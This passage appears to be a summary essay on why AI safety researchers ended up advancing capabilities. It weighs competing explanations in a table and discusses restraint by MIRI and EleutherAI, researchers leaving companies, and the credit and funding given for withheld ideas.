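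Capabilities may also have been much easier to advance than safety. A capabilities researcher in 2019 could see within days whether a model had improved, and could expect more money if it had. Safety researchers had no comparable measure of whether a method would control a system far more capable than any that existed. Even people with excellent judgement who worked equally hard on both would probably have made faster progress on capabilities. Ambitious people who heard warnings about AGI also learned that it might be possible and enormously important, which would have drawn some of them into building it. On this view, the record is disappointing but doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, unless they had a better option.

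Other defenders think the plan was right because whoever builds AI decides how much care to take, so people who worry about it should be among the builders. One commenter argues that if all the worried people had stayed away, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have continued more slowly, but alignment researchers might have wasted the extra time by avoiding the study of real models for fear of advancing capabilities. Amodei gave a version of this argument in 2017, so it was not invented to excuse GPT-3.

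Marks defends the research itself. Besides arguing that better-aligned products are more valuable, he thinks researchers can't do good science if they avoid every question that might bear on capabilities, and that keeping the answers secret stops others from building on them. He says he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He isn't convinced that those choices made things worse, but says he would change course if someone showed him that they had. He argues that today's models could do far more damage than they have done, and mostly don't because they refrain from it. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but thinks most of this was luck.

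Marks compared himself to an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help the army fight. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it by imagining a peace movement before the First World War whose leaders went to work on accurate weapons and attracted huge investment in them. Each engineer might still save lives, but the movement could no longer tell who was trying to prevent the war.

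Enthusiasm for AI deserves more weight than it usually gets as a reason safety researchers advanced capabilities. LessWrong grew partly out of transhumanism, a movement to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology, and many of its members wanted powerful AI before they feared it. One commenter contrasts them with AI ethics researchers, who tend to dislike AI and have not accidentally advanced it. Amodei also says he entered the field out of curiosity and excitement.

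### Evidence that could separate the explanations

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The reasons change or fail, but the work goes on | Ngo's account of the overhang arguments supports it; Christiano's and Irving's departures don't |
| Honest disagreement | People with the same beliefs choose similar work, whoever pays them | No systematic data |
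| Capabilities are easier | Safety researchers outside the companies also advance capabilities more | Mixed: EleutherAI did, MIRI apparently didn't |
| A deliberate plan | Early statements of the plan, followed by its promised safety steps | Amodei described one in 2017, but OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 almost at once |
| Alignment makes products better | Safety and commercial value rise together | InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 |

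A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would follow people who received job offers from AI companies. Researchers could record each person's beliefs about risk before the decision, then check a few years later how the views of those who accepted and those who declined had changed. If the two groups started with similar views and only the employees became less worried, the job probably contributed. Employees might also have learned something reassuring that outsiders could not see, so researchers should ask them for their reasons.

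### People who held back or left

MIRI adopted the most formal policy of restraint. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, explained why MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because publication promised a particular safety benefit. Clark, then at OpenAI, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

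In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Outsiders can't know whether keeping the results private prevented any harm, because they don't know what MIRI found. Ngo believes MIRI had hoped to build AGI itself, using its own theory of intelligence. If so, secrecy might have protected that plan as well as avoided helping others build AI.

EleutherAI is a less typical member of this group. According to EleutherAI, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. It published a large collection of training text that year and two families of language models in 2021, when hardly any large models were public. The paper *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a group that did its research entirely in public, so anyone could watch and contribute at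 every stage.

Yet some members pressed the group not to publicise step-by-step prompting, and Leahy has said that the group delayed or withheld other discoveries because they might be dangerous. A pseudonymous researcher called Janus also knew about the technique more than a year before it became common and, as Ngo understands it, kept fairly quiet for the same reason. Google researchers published a paper on it in January 2022, and the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* on Gwern's website now lists many studies, so the silence at most delayed the technique's spread. The member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team who had argued for silence at EleutherAI isn't sure they would do so again.

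Interest in the technology and a belief in openness were enough to lead EleutherAI's volunteers to help spread capabilities, without a large company's salaries or a product to sell. MIRI's researchers shared many of the same fears but worked mainly on theory, and their work produced no widely used AI system. This suggests that the kind of work people choose matters at least as much as who employs them.

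Some people left the companies for smaller institutions. Christiano and Hilton went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, and a commenter argued that this counts against Ngo's view that people are drawn to whatever seems most powerful. Ngo replied that prestige mostly affects where people go first, that they then tend to do what their colleagues approve of, and that after a few years they have less to gain by staying. He may be right, but his theory is hard to test because it can explain both staying and leaving.

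Leaving isn't always permanent. Ngo left DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge for less money and prestige, then joined OpenAI the following year. Christiano, who had left OpenAI, now sits on the board of the foundation that controls it.

### Credit and money for restraint

Kulveit's complaint that his group got almost no credit for the ideas it held back is part of a larger argument about who gets recognized. He points to Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for leaving OpenAI on principle and warning the public. Kulveit argues that people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there, and that someone with even better foresight would never have joined and would have had trouble getting noticed. Ngo concedes that the same applies to him, since his prestige and savings come partly from OpenAI.

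As a rough test, another commenter searched YouTube for Ngo and for Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician known for his theoretical work at MIRI. The commenter found many talks and podcasts for Ngo but only a couple of presentations for Garrabrant. Part of the difference may come from how technical Garrabrant's research is, or from how much each of them enjoys giving talks. The commenter also noted that people who refuse to join a company often look exactly like people it would never have hired.

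Restraint does earn respect in some places. Habryka says that working on capabilities at an AI company badly damages a person's reputation in his circle, and that he would much sooner invite Garrabrant to a private event than a former employee of such a company. A grant-maker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, recalls telling Leahy that the fund didn't want to support EleutherAI because its work looked mostly like capabilities research.

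The evidence on money is mixed too. Days after announcing its secrecy policy, MIRI (2018) opened a fundraiser that brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million. Kulveit's group has received about $2 million, according to a commenter who looked up its grants, and Kulveit says the group has been growing reasonably fast since 2026. These sums are respectable for small research groups but tiny beside the $400 million that Aschenbrenner's fund put into one chip company. Kulveit doesn't think the newer funding changes his basic argument that people get little credit for what they choose not to do, though he accepts that such credit is hard to assign.

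One reader suggested a way for researchers to prove that they had withheld a capability idea. A researcher could write the idea down and publish only its hash, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what it says. Once someone else had published the idea, the researcher could release the text, and anyone could check that it matched the code. Another commenter had considered doing this but decided it was too much trouble. To show that an idea was good, and not one of many vague guesses, the researcher would have to develop it in detail and perhaps run experiments, which is most of the work of advancing capabilities.
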